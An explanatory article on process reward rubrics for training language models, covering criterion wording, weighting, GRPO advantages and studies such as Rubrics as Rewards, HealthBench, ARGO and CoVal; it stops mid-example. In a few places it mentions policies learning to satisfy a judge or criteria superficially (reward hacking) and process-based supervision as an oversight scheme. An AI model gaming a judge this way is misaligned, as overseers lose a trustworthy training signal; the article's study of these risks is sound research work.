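# Process reward rubrics: scoring model behaviour against graded criteria

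## What a process reward rubric is

A process reward rubric is a written list of criteria for judging how a language model reached its answer, and often the answer as well. A judge, usually a second language model, checks the work against each criterion. A formula turns the verdicts into a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-reward work becomes more likely. The term "rubric" comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics for language models in the same way, as explicit criteria in plain language, separate enough that a judge can check each one alone.

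Developers want such lists because much useful work has no answer key. For example, a medical explanation can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important warning. Even where an answer key exists, it gives no information about the steps used to reach the answer.

### One answer, scored twice

Suppose a user asks a model to simplify the fraction 16/64, and the model replies: "Cancel the 6 on the top against the 6 on the bottom. That leaves 1/4." The answer is right, but the method is invalid, because on 16/62 it would give 1/2 instead of 8/31.

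A judge that gives a single rating from 1 to 10 (a Likert score) might return a 7. Nobody can tell from the 7 whether the three missing points are for the bad method or for the thin explanation. Now let the judge apply five criteria, with weights invented for the purpose:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer is 1/4 | 3 | met |
| The response names a common factor of 16 and 64 | 2 | not met |
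| Every operation is valid for fractions in general | 3 | not met |
| The response shows how it got from question to answer | 1 | met |
| The response is at most three sentences long | 1 | met |

The response meets criteria worth 5 of the 10 points, so the rubric reward is 0.5. That number alone is no more informative than a score of 7, but the rubric also gives a verdict on each criterion. The verdicts show where the fault is, and a developer who disagrees with a verdict or a criterion's weight can change that line without changing the others.

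### Policy, rollout, judge, reward

The model under training is the policy. One output that it produces during training is a rollout, which includes any reasoning and any tool calls (searches, commands, file edits) on the way to the final text. Many papers call the judge a verifier or a grader. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the rubric reward for a prompt $x$ and a response $\hat{y}$ as

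$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty. Weights often come from labels such as Essential or Optional.

A process reward depends on how the policy reached its answer, while an outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. In mathematics, the usual outcome reward is an exact answer check. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this check is itself the smallest possible rubric, with a single criterion, "the output matches the known answer", and a weight of 1. The digit-cancelling response scores a perfect 1 on that rubric.

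For open-ended tasks, the established source of reward is a preference-trained reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a model to give the preferred response the higher score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard form, the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers $i$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over many pairs, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. Adding 10 to every score doesn't affect the probabilities or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between scores.

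A trained reward model produces one number per response, and the grounds for that number are implicit in the model's parameters, so nobody can edit them directly. Gunjal and colleagues add that these models tend to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting. A rubric puts the grounds in writing first. It still relies on learned judgement, because the judge that decides whether "every operation is valid" is itself a trained model that makes errors. Lambert notes that language models acting as judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The case for rubrics therefore rests more on people being able to read and change the standard than on the judge being better in general.

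### What the judge scores, and what the criteria are about

"Process" can refer to what the judge scores or to what the criteria are about, and papers often conflate the two. A designer has to choose whether the judge scores the final response, the whole trajectory (every line of reasoning and every tool call), or one step. For any of these, the designer also has to choose whether the criteria are about the result or how the policy reached it.

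*SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains agents on long software-engineering tasks, calls its judge a rubric process reward model. The criteria cover how the agent located the fault, inspected the code, edited it and validated the change. But the judge gives one score between 0 and 1 to the whole completed rollout, rather than scoring each step. This is because the training data consist of preferences between whole trajectories and contain no labels for steps. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, the score can still give a failed attempt more credit than another if it came closer to the faulty code.

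*FaithMed* (2026), on medical reasoning, also uses process criteria but applies them step by step. The judge marks each search or answer step against the parts of the rubric relevant at that point, and the method compares the step only with others from a similar position with similar evidence.

Steps can be scored without process criteria. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier method, GRPO-VPS, that measures the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer at the end of each step. This measurement is about the result, even though it is taken at every step.

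"Process rubric" can mean a rubric that applies process criteria to a whole output or one that scores each step. Chen and colleagues use it both ways. They define a process-level rubric as one that evaluates each individual derivation or action, yet they list *SWE-TRACE* among process-level rewards. It is safer to use "process reward" for any reward that depends on how the policy reached the result, and to add "step-level" where each step has its own score.

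Designers also disagree about how to score a right answer reached by a bad method. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) puts factual criteria (sub-answers and final results) and process criteria into one rubric, but grants the full reward as soon as the response meets every factual criterion. Process criteria count only when the response misses a factual one. This reasonably protects a policy that finds a sound route the rubric's author never thought of. But if "the answer is 1/4" is the only factual criterion, the digit-cancelling response gets full marks. Listing the intermediate results as factual criteria too would prevent this.

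*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its judge rates the reasoning and disregards the final product, so a plan earns nothing extra if the code later passes its tests. For code, the judge rates task understanding, plan quality, coherence between steps, support for the actions taken, and "non-leakage". *AutoRubric* (2025) falls between these positions. It works on problems that combine images and text, and it computes an outcome reward and a rubric reward separately, then mixes them using a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the rubric counts.

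In AI safety, "process-based supervision" can have another meaning. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains one version, in which the training signal never depends on the real-world consequences of the AI's actions. An auditor rates each proposed action before anyone carries it out. The AI may think for hours beforehand in a form that no human can follow, so the auditor does not read its reasoning.

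### How a reward becomes an update

A reward of 0.5 means little until there is something to compare it with. Many rubric methods get the comparison from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the central quantity, the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$:

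$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\{r_1, \dots, r_G\})}{\text{std}(\{r_1, \dots, r_G\})}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the rollout's text more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update.

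Take four rollouts for the prompt about 16/64, and score them both with the five criteria above and with an exact answer check.

| Rollout | Rubric reward | Advantage | Answer check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides top and bottom by 16, gets 1/4 | 1.0 | +1.37 | 1 | +1 |
| B: cancels the 6s, gets 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.34 | 1 | +1 |
| C: divides top and bottom by 4, stops at 4/16 | 0.7 | +0.34 | 0 | −1 |
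| D: subtracts 10 from top and bottom, gets 6/54 | 0.2 | −1.37 | 0 | −1 |

The rubric rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, so A's advantage is 0.4 / 0.29, or about 1.37. Under the answer check, training reinforces digit-cancelling as strongly as proper division. Under the rubric, it slightly discourages digit-cancelling and encourages C, which is valid but unfinished. It is debatable whether a wrong answer should score higher than a right one. Whether it does depends on the weights, and the final answer would need a weight above 5, instead of 3, for B to overtake C.

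Each response's advantage is relative to its group. B has a negative advantage only because the other responses scored higher on average, and it would have a positive one if grouped with three copies of D. When all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt in that round. An answer check produces such ties whenever the policy gets all four answers right or all four wrong. A rubric breaks many of these ties, which is a large part of its appeal on hard tasks.

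Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose three rollouts score 0.7 and the fourth scores 0.8 because the judge marked one more minor criterion as met. The fourth rollout's advantage is then 1.73, larger than A's, even though A was the only fully correct solution in its group. The update is just as large if the judge was wrong about that criterion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a variant that omits the division because it inflates the weight of prompts on which nearly all rollouts score alike. However, the variant also gives less weight to prompts that only one rollout in the group solves, which may be the most instructive of all.

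In this basic form, GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, so training makes a sound step in a poor rollout less probable along with the rest. The step-level methods are meant to address this problem.

### How the field got here

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced written standards to language-model training in 2022 with Constitutional AI. According to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, a model used a written set of principles to critique training data and to produce pairs of better and worse responses, which developers could then use for preference training. The same principles applied to every prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution as the standard that applies before the prompt is known, and a rubric as that standard adapted to a particular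 prompt.

The practice of scoring individual steps came from work on mathematics problems. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on grade-school problems and found similar final performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 model-written solutions, as positive, negative or neutral. The team trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct, multiplied the step probabilities into one score per solution, and used that score to pick the highest-scoring of many attempts at a problem. The chosen solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, well above the rate for solutions chosen by an outcome-trained reward model.

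The two reward models were hard to compare fairly because they had been trained on quite different data. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that kept the solutions identical and varied only the type of supervision, using a large reward model in place of the human labellers. Process supervision again did better. This work differs from a rubric reward because the labels recorded whether a step was correct and reasonable without reference to a list of criteria, and because nobody trained the solution-writing model on the scores. The result therefore applies to choosing among solutions and does not show what step scores do as a training signal.

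*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), also from OpenAI, brought something close to a modern rubric into reinforcement learning. It builds the rubric from propositions about a response, such as that it contains judgmental language criticising the user's request. A grader model answers yes or no to each proposition, and the method uses the probability of "yes" as a feature. Rules then rank combinations of propositions as ideal, less good or unacceptable, with separate rules for prompts that call for a flat refusal, a gentle refusal or compliance. The criteria were still general and covered a single domain.

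Criteria for individual prompts became prominent in 2025 with HealthBench, a benchmark for evaluating models on 5,000 clinical conversations. Physicians wrote its detailed rubrics, and it reports an overall score and scores on five axes.

In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used prompt-specific rubrics as rewards. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 16 responses per prompt, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best variant beat training on a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA gain is smaller but is more independent evidence, because that test doesn't use a rubric.

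That best variant replaced the weighted sum with a holistic score, for which the judge saw the whole rubric and returned one rating from 1 to 10. Much of the improvement also came from the reference answers. In a further experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, the plain rating led to a score of 23.9%, a rating with the reference answer in view to 31.7%, and a rating with a rubric derived from the reference answer to 35.9%. When the model wrote the rubric without a reference answer, the score was 32.0%, barely above the score with the reference answer and no rubric.

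## How the criteria are written

Gunjal and colleagues list four properties a rubric should have. It should be based on expert knowledge, ideally from people, or else from a good proxy such as a reference answer. It should cover several aspects of quality, including accuracy, completeness and safety, and name common mistakes. It should mark some criteria as more important than others, so that a factual error lowers the score more than clumsy style does. Each criterion should also be self-contained, so that a judge can check it in isolation and without specialist knowledge.

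### Wording a criterion

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns these general aims into rules in its instructions to GPT-4.1, which drafted the rubrics.

One rule is to put a single requirement in each criterion. An example of a bad criterion is that the response names George Washington as the first US president and mentions that he served two terms. If a response gets only one of these right, both a pass and a fail are misleading. Splitting the criterion in two fixes this, but the weights may then need to change. If the original had a weight of 3 and each new criterion also gets 3, the two facts together count twice as much as before relative to the rest of the rubric.

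A response can also lose points under two criteria for the same mistake. Gunjal and colleagues give a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). One criterion requires the formula "base deficit × body weight × 0.3", and another requires the response to show that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780. A response with the wrong formula fails both and loses 8 of the 22 points. Merging the criteria would fix this, as would changing the second to require only that the arithmetic follows from whatever formula the response used.

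There is also a statistical argument for splitting, which Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, set out. Suppose the judge's score on each criterion contains a random error with variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are independent. The variance of the combined reward is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

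where $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. The five criteria for simplifying 16/64 had weights of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 1, which gives 100/24, or about 4.2. So the reward is about a quarter as noisy, in variance, as a single verdict. As Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge, this works only for independent errors. If a confident tone misleads the judge on every criterion at once, having more criteria doesn't help.

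A criterion can have two verdicts, met or not met, or several levels. Zhang and colleagues want criteria to be objective and have two verdicts. They reject "the response must be accurate" as too vague and approve of requiring the response to list exactly three examples. But some qualities come in degrees. With an invented criterion such as "Discusses the study's limitations, 0 to 4", two judges could easily disagree about whether a response deserves a 2 or a 3. The criterion improves if each level has a description, for example 0 for no limitation, 2 for either the small sample or the missing control group, and 4 for both.

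Bhattarai and colleagues use graded criteria of this kind. The judge can award from 0 to the criterion's full weight, and each criterion has required elements, a scoring guide, expected keywords and a method of verification. Shan and Shao describe level descriptors as a middle ground between yes-or-no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number. In the invented example, two yes-or-no criteria worth 2 points each could replace the levels and would be simpler to judge. Levels are more useful for a quality that can't be split into separate facts, such as how well an explanation suits a beginner.

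Negative criteria are harder to word consistently than one would expect. *Chasing the Tail* requires that "yes" always mean the response is good. Gunjal and colleagues explain in a footnote that they word their Pitfall criteria, which cover common mistakes, in this way, for example "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one adds to the reward. However, they instruct the rubric-writing model to do the opposite, with descriptions that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and carry a weight of −1 or −2.

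The printed rubrics word Pitfalls inconsistently. In the acidosis rubric, the Pitfall is failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection, so a negative weight makes sense. In a chemistry rubric, the Pitfall is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility constants, and its weight is also −1. A judge that took this literally would mark a correct response as meeting the criterion, and the formula would then deduct a point. The repaired version is "The response avoids assuming that…", with a weight of +1. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating would probably work out the intended meaning, but a weighted sum applies the −1 as written.

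The last rule about wording is that the criterion should contain the answer. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" should be "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa", so that the judge doesn't have to supply the answer. Similarly, a criterion about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics should list the three winners. This matters most when the judge is a small, cheap model. The drawback is that the author's mistakes and preferences carry over into the grading. The acidosis rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 mEq (milliequivalents) in the first four hours, because that is the figure in the reference answer. A response that recommended a different dose would fail the criterion, even if it justified that dose well.

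Zhang and colleagues also suggest making the criteria hard enough that a response fails about half of them. This suits GRPO, because a criterion has no effect on any advantage if every rollout in a group meets it or every rollout fails it.

### One list for all prompts, or one for each

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt is a lot of work, so Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list that gave equal weight to whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. The policy trained on this list did worse than those trained on prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes people typically make on it.

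The fixed list also breaks the rule about self-contained criteria. To decide whether a response about acidosis "contains correct information without factual errors", the judge has to know the medicine. The criterion about 150 mEq tests the same requirement without this problem. The comparison is a little unfair to general lists, though, because only the prompt-specific rubrics contained information from the reference answers. Some of the gap could come from that information rather than from the rubrics being specific.

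One clear advantage of a general list is that a person can read all of it. The medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues has 20,166 prompts and about 155,000 criteria, far more than anyone is likely to check by hand. Two of the methods below take an intermediate approach and produce a list for each domain, such as competition mathematics or chat.

### Experts and reference answers

The most direct way to get criteria is to have an expert read the prompt and write down what a good response needs. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench this way. Few fields have a similar set because expert time is expensive, and Gunjal and colleagues give this scarcity as their reason for using language models to write criteria instead.

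Their model writes the criteria from the question and the reference answer, with instructions to treat the reference as guidance that may be incomplete. It gives each criterion a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. It wrote about 7.5 criteria per question, close to the minimum of 7.

The reference answer sometimes gives little guidance. The chemistry question mentioned above is about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably a garbling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. From this, the model produced seven criteria, including one with a weight of 4 for explaining how immulcifiers modify solubility. A policy trained on this rubric earns reward for discussing a substance that doesn't exist, and it might lose reward for pointing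 out the error.

HealthBench's prompts already had human-written rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues included those rubrics in their experiment to allow a direct comparison. They held out 1,000 prompts and trained on about 3,500 of the others. In every row below, the judge gave a single overall rating, and the rows differ in the information the judge received.

| What the judge had | Score on HealthBench |
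|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by human experts | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" the rating against a reference answer. The gap is 0.3 points, which is negligible on 1,000 prompts, and they give no error bars. Another policy in the paper, trained on rubrics that the same model wrote with reference answers, scores 37.2% on the same prompts, compared with 35.9% in the table. The two runs may have differed in some detail, but scores evidently move by a point or so for reasons unrelated to the rubric's source. A more modest reading is that a rubric alone and a reference answer alone each add about 8 points over the plain rating, and both together add 12.

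The human-written rubrics did no better than the synthetic ones, which is a little surprising because they come from the same collection as the rubrics used in the test and should have had an advantage. On this benchmark, a model with a reference answer therefore seems to be an adequate substitute for an expert writing criteria. The approach still depends on expertise, however. HealthBench also supplies model answers for most of its prompts, and clinicians did much of the work by vetting them.

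Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics that different models wrote without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen-72B's each to 32.7%, o3-mini's to 32.4%, Qwen-7B's to 31.9% and Qwen-32B's to 31.1%. The researchers conclude that larger or more capable models generally write better rubrics. GPT-4o's rubrics did lead to the highest score, but Qwen-7B's beat Qwen-32B's, and most of the scores are too close together to rank. Giving o3-mini a reference answer raised its result from 32.4% to 35.9%, which is a bigger difference than changing the model made.

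### Criteria from comparisons, documents and mistakes

Where no one has written reference answers, researchers can show a model two responses to the same prompt and have it write criteria that separate them. Shan and Shao list this method, contrastive generation, among the main ways of producing rubrics. Criteria written from a good response and a bad one tend to describe faults that a half-trained policy has already stopped making. Zhang and colleagues compare two strong responses instead.

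Their reason is mathematical. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose strength is a number $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r$ is the reward. With $\beta = 0.2$, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^5$, about 148, while a reward of 0.5 multiplies it by only about 12. Training therefore pushes the policy mainly towards whatever scores highest, and confusing a great response with a merely good one does far more damage than confusing two poor ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate, assuming that response quality is spread evenly, that a reward which ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly can still come close to the best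 possible result.

GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A pool of responses from other models is then scored with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds, splits, rewrites or deletes criteria based on how they differ. This cycle can repeat. All of this happens before training begins, whereas some other methods keep revising the rubric while the policy learns.

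In one example, the prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses both diagnose a clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion that urgent imaging is necessary to confirm the diagnosis, with a weight of 2, and a minor one about other nerves that the clot may affect. The scores become 25 and 22 out of 27. (The winning response also gets the point for the other nerves, although the version in the paper names only one nerve. Either the paper shortened the response or the judge made a mistake.)

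The researchers tested the method by training Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, on medical prompts. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the trained model scored 0.300 on HealthBench. Revising the rubrics once using a pair of responses from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, lowered the score slightly to 0.291, while using a pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 0.316. Four rounds of revision using responses from 16 models raised it to 0.351. The trained model's win rate against a stronger model also rose, from 21.7% to 34.4%, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the wins, so HealthBench is the better evidence. The revised rubrics were still poor at telling strong responses apart. They agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 47.9% of pairs of strong responses, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

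Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, base their criteria on documents instead of responses, using about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A language model summarises each document's type, main contribution, central concepts and style of reasoning. It then writes questions about the document, each with a supporting passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A further pass adds expected terms and hints for verification, and an automatic check discards incomplete items.

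During training, the policy receives only the question, while the judge also receives the response, the rubric and the passage. The policy never receives the passage, so it can't earn reward by copying from it. Because the rubrics exist before training starts, a large model can write them once and a smaller, cheaper one can do the repeated judging.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way, and its average reward on unseen questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents reached 41.8%. These figures come from the same judge that supplied the training reward, and the researchers haven't checked that judge against human graders, so the policy may partly have learned to produce whatever this judge scores highly. The results on outside tests are more informative. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and by 0.9 and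 2.8 points on two mathematics benchmarks. But GPQA is a four-option test, so the original model did no better than guessing, and some of the gain might come from following the answer format more reliably. The results also come from a single training run.

Criteria can also come from mistakes, the source most closely tied to process. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) collect reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. A language model condenses each trace to the steps that influenced the answer, compares it with the correct solution where there is one, and describes what went wrong. The resulting rubric for a domain has roughly 250 items, each with three fields: a description of the error in under 25 words, a keyword for the kind of problem where it can occur, and details that help a judge recognise it.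 For the 16/64 problem, an item might have the description "cancels matching digits instead of common factors", the keyword "fractions", and a note to check whether the cancelled symbols are factors.

To judge a new trace, a model picks the relevant keywords and then checks only the items filed under them. If any item applies, the trace counts as incorrect, with no weighting or partial credit.

With the rubric, the judge flags many more traces as wrong, including correct ones. On competition mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 16% of the traces with wrong answers without the rubric and 61% with it. But the published figures imply that the share of correct traces it accepted fell from about 92% to 56%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, rose modestly from 0.538 to 0.586. It rose more on software tasks, from 0.561 to 0.677, and did not improve on a mix of philosophy and psychology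 questions. When Weir and colleagues ran the judge on the same traces from which they had extracted the errors, it still missed at least a third of the incorrect ones, so errors are evidently hard to find without the correct answer, even with a description of them.

These tests count a judge's verdict as right if it matches whether the final answer is correct. A judge that flagged the bad step in the digit-cancelling solution to 16/64 would therefore lose credit, because the answer is correct. Someone who wants to reward good reasoning would still want the judge to flag that step.

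An inconsistent judge can still provide a useful reward. Weir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a cheaper judge, Amazon Nova Lite. The policy's accuracy rose from 5.5% before training to 10.5% with a judge that had no rubric, 15.2% with the error rubric, and 16.1% with an exact check against known answers. The rubric came from 200 incorrect traces, while the exact check needed answers to all 1,400 training problems. The scores after training are the highest the policy reached at any point, which overstates the results of all three methods. On software tasks, the rubric-trained policy solved two of 80 problems (2.5%).

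### Criteria from people's preferences

Many companies already have a standard for good responses in the form of a reward model trained on human preferences, but nobody can read it. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method from OpenAI that searches for a written rubric with the same preferences as the reward model. Given a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the reward model assigns a probability that $y_1$ is better, and so does a language-model judge that follows the rubric. ARGO looks for

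$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),\ p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

where KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reward model is 90% sure that $y_1$ is better, a rubric that leads the judge to 85% beats one that leads it to 50%.

The search itself uses reinforcement learning. A model proposes rubrics, a fixed judge applies each one to many pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to propose the rubrics that agree best with the reward model. The instructions for the next round reflect what worked and what didn't. The output is one rubric for a whole domain.

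ARGO is meant to describe an existing standard accurately, faults included, rather than to produce a good one. Sodhi and colleagues applied it to a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The resulting rubric ranks relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy, and describes deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also lists a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone. The rubric from a second reward model, trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies, emphasises following instructions, avoiding invention and refusing briefly. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons were broken, and the extracted rubric likewise gave function a low priority.

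These descriptions are incomplete. The rubric matched the ordinary users' reward model on only about 76% of held-out pairs. A single rubric is also coarse when the domain mixes different kinds of text, such as sales reports and legal documents. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether a developer could delete an unwanted preference from the rubric, train on the edited version and get a policy without that preference.

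Early proposals in the search for the experts' rubric contained many overrides, such as a rule that an invented citation caps the overall score at 3. Later proposals mostly dropped the caps and explicit weights and left the judge to combine the criteria, and they agreed better with the reward model. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that a single overall rating worked better than a weighted sum.

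Another OpenAI project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), asked members of the public for criteria directly. It recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

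Language models cleaned the raw material by removing entries that weren't criteria ("+1", "I like this"), contradicted themselves ("be neutral and take a position on one side"), were unclear, or had little to do with the prompt. This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria, which Hitzig and colleagues released in two versions.

The full version keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, along with their ratings. Each criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater. Many of the criteria conflict, so no response can fully satisfy all of them. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

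For the core version, language models and human reviewers rewrote every criterion so that meeting it is good, merged duplicates, and kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. A response's score is the share of these it meets. This version is much closer to a usable rubric, but removing conflicts means favouring some participants' views over others. In the Senegal example, some participants wanted the response limited to the economic advantages, but the core list includes a criterion about how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

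Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new responses to 140 of the prompts, using 982 people, some from the original group and some new. When a rubric scored one response above another, a given person agreed a little over 60% of the time. The group's combined ranking agreed more often, 75% of the time for the full version and 76% for the core, so four criteria predicted the group's preferences as well as fifteen did. They present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. They warn that a policy trained to maximise these scores could learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially, and could amplify any biases the participants wrote into them.

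## Four importance categories applied to one answer

Turning verdicts on separate criteria into a reward requires deciding how much each criterion counts. Gunjal and colleagues use four importance categories: Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. Their rubric-writing model gives every criterion a category and a number. A formula can then add up the verdicts, or the judge can read the labelled criteria and choose an overall rating.

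### The categories and their weights

The table lists the category definitions given in the rubric-writing model's instructions, two sets of weights, and each category's share of the criteria in the medical and science training sets.

| Category | Definition | Dataset weight | Category weight | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts or safety checks; a response without them is invalid | 5 | 1.0 | 30.7% | 28.4% |
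| Important | Key reasoning, completeness or clarity; strongly affects quality | 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 1 to 2 | 0.3 | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes or omissions for this prompt | −1 or −2 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 14.5% |

The dataset weights are the numbers the model writes next to each criterion. The ranges in the table come from the medical instructions, while the science instructions allow any weight from 1 to 5 for the three positive categories. The category weights are the ones in the training formula, and the researchers chose them by hand.

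The two sets of weights are fairly similar for the first three categories but differ for Pitfalls, which count almost as much as Essential criteria in the training formula but at most two fifths as much in the dataset. Given the medical shares, Pitfalls carry about 16% of the total weight in the training formula and about 6% in the dataset, taking the middle of each range.

Other schemes assign weights differently. *MetaRubric* (2026) has four similar classes (nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication) and gives contraindications the highest weight. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, uses a scale from −3 to +3, so the worst errors count as much as the most important merits. There is evidently no standard for how much a mistake should count relative to an omission.

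### Two answers to the bicarbonate question

The rubric for the acidosis question shows how much these choices can matter. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate but recommends only about 150 mEq in the first four hours. This example illustrates scoring and is not medical advice.

The two answers here are invented. Answer A restates the patient's data, explains that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment, multiplies 40 × 65 × 0.3 to get 780 mEq, and recommends giving all of it. It doesn't mention any risks. Answer B says only "150 mEq over four hours, a partial correction to avoid complications."

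| Criterion, shortened | Category weight | Dataset weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 1.0 (Essential) | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 (Essential) | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains that the first dose is partial, to avoid complications | 0.7 (Important) | 4 | not met | met |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 before noting the adjusted dose | 0.7 (Important) | 3 | disputable | not met |
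| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 (Optional) | 2 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 (Important) | 3 | met | not met |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | 0.9 (Pitfall) | −1 | falls into it | avoids it |

The category weights add up to 5.3. The normalised weighted sum divides the weight a response earns by this total. A response earns the Pitfall's 0.9 by avoiding the mistake, so B scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 5.3, or 0.49.

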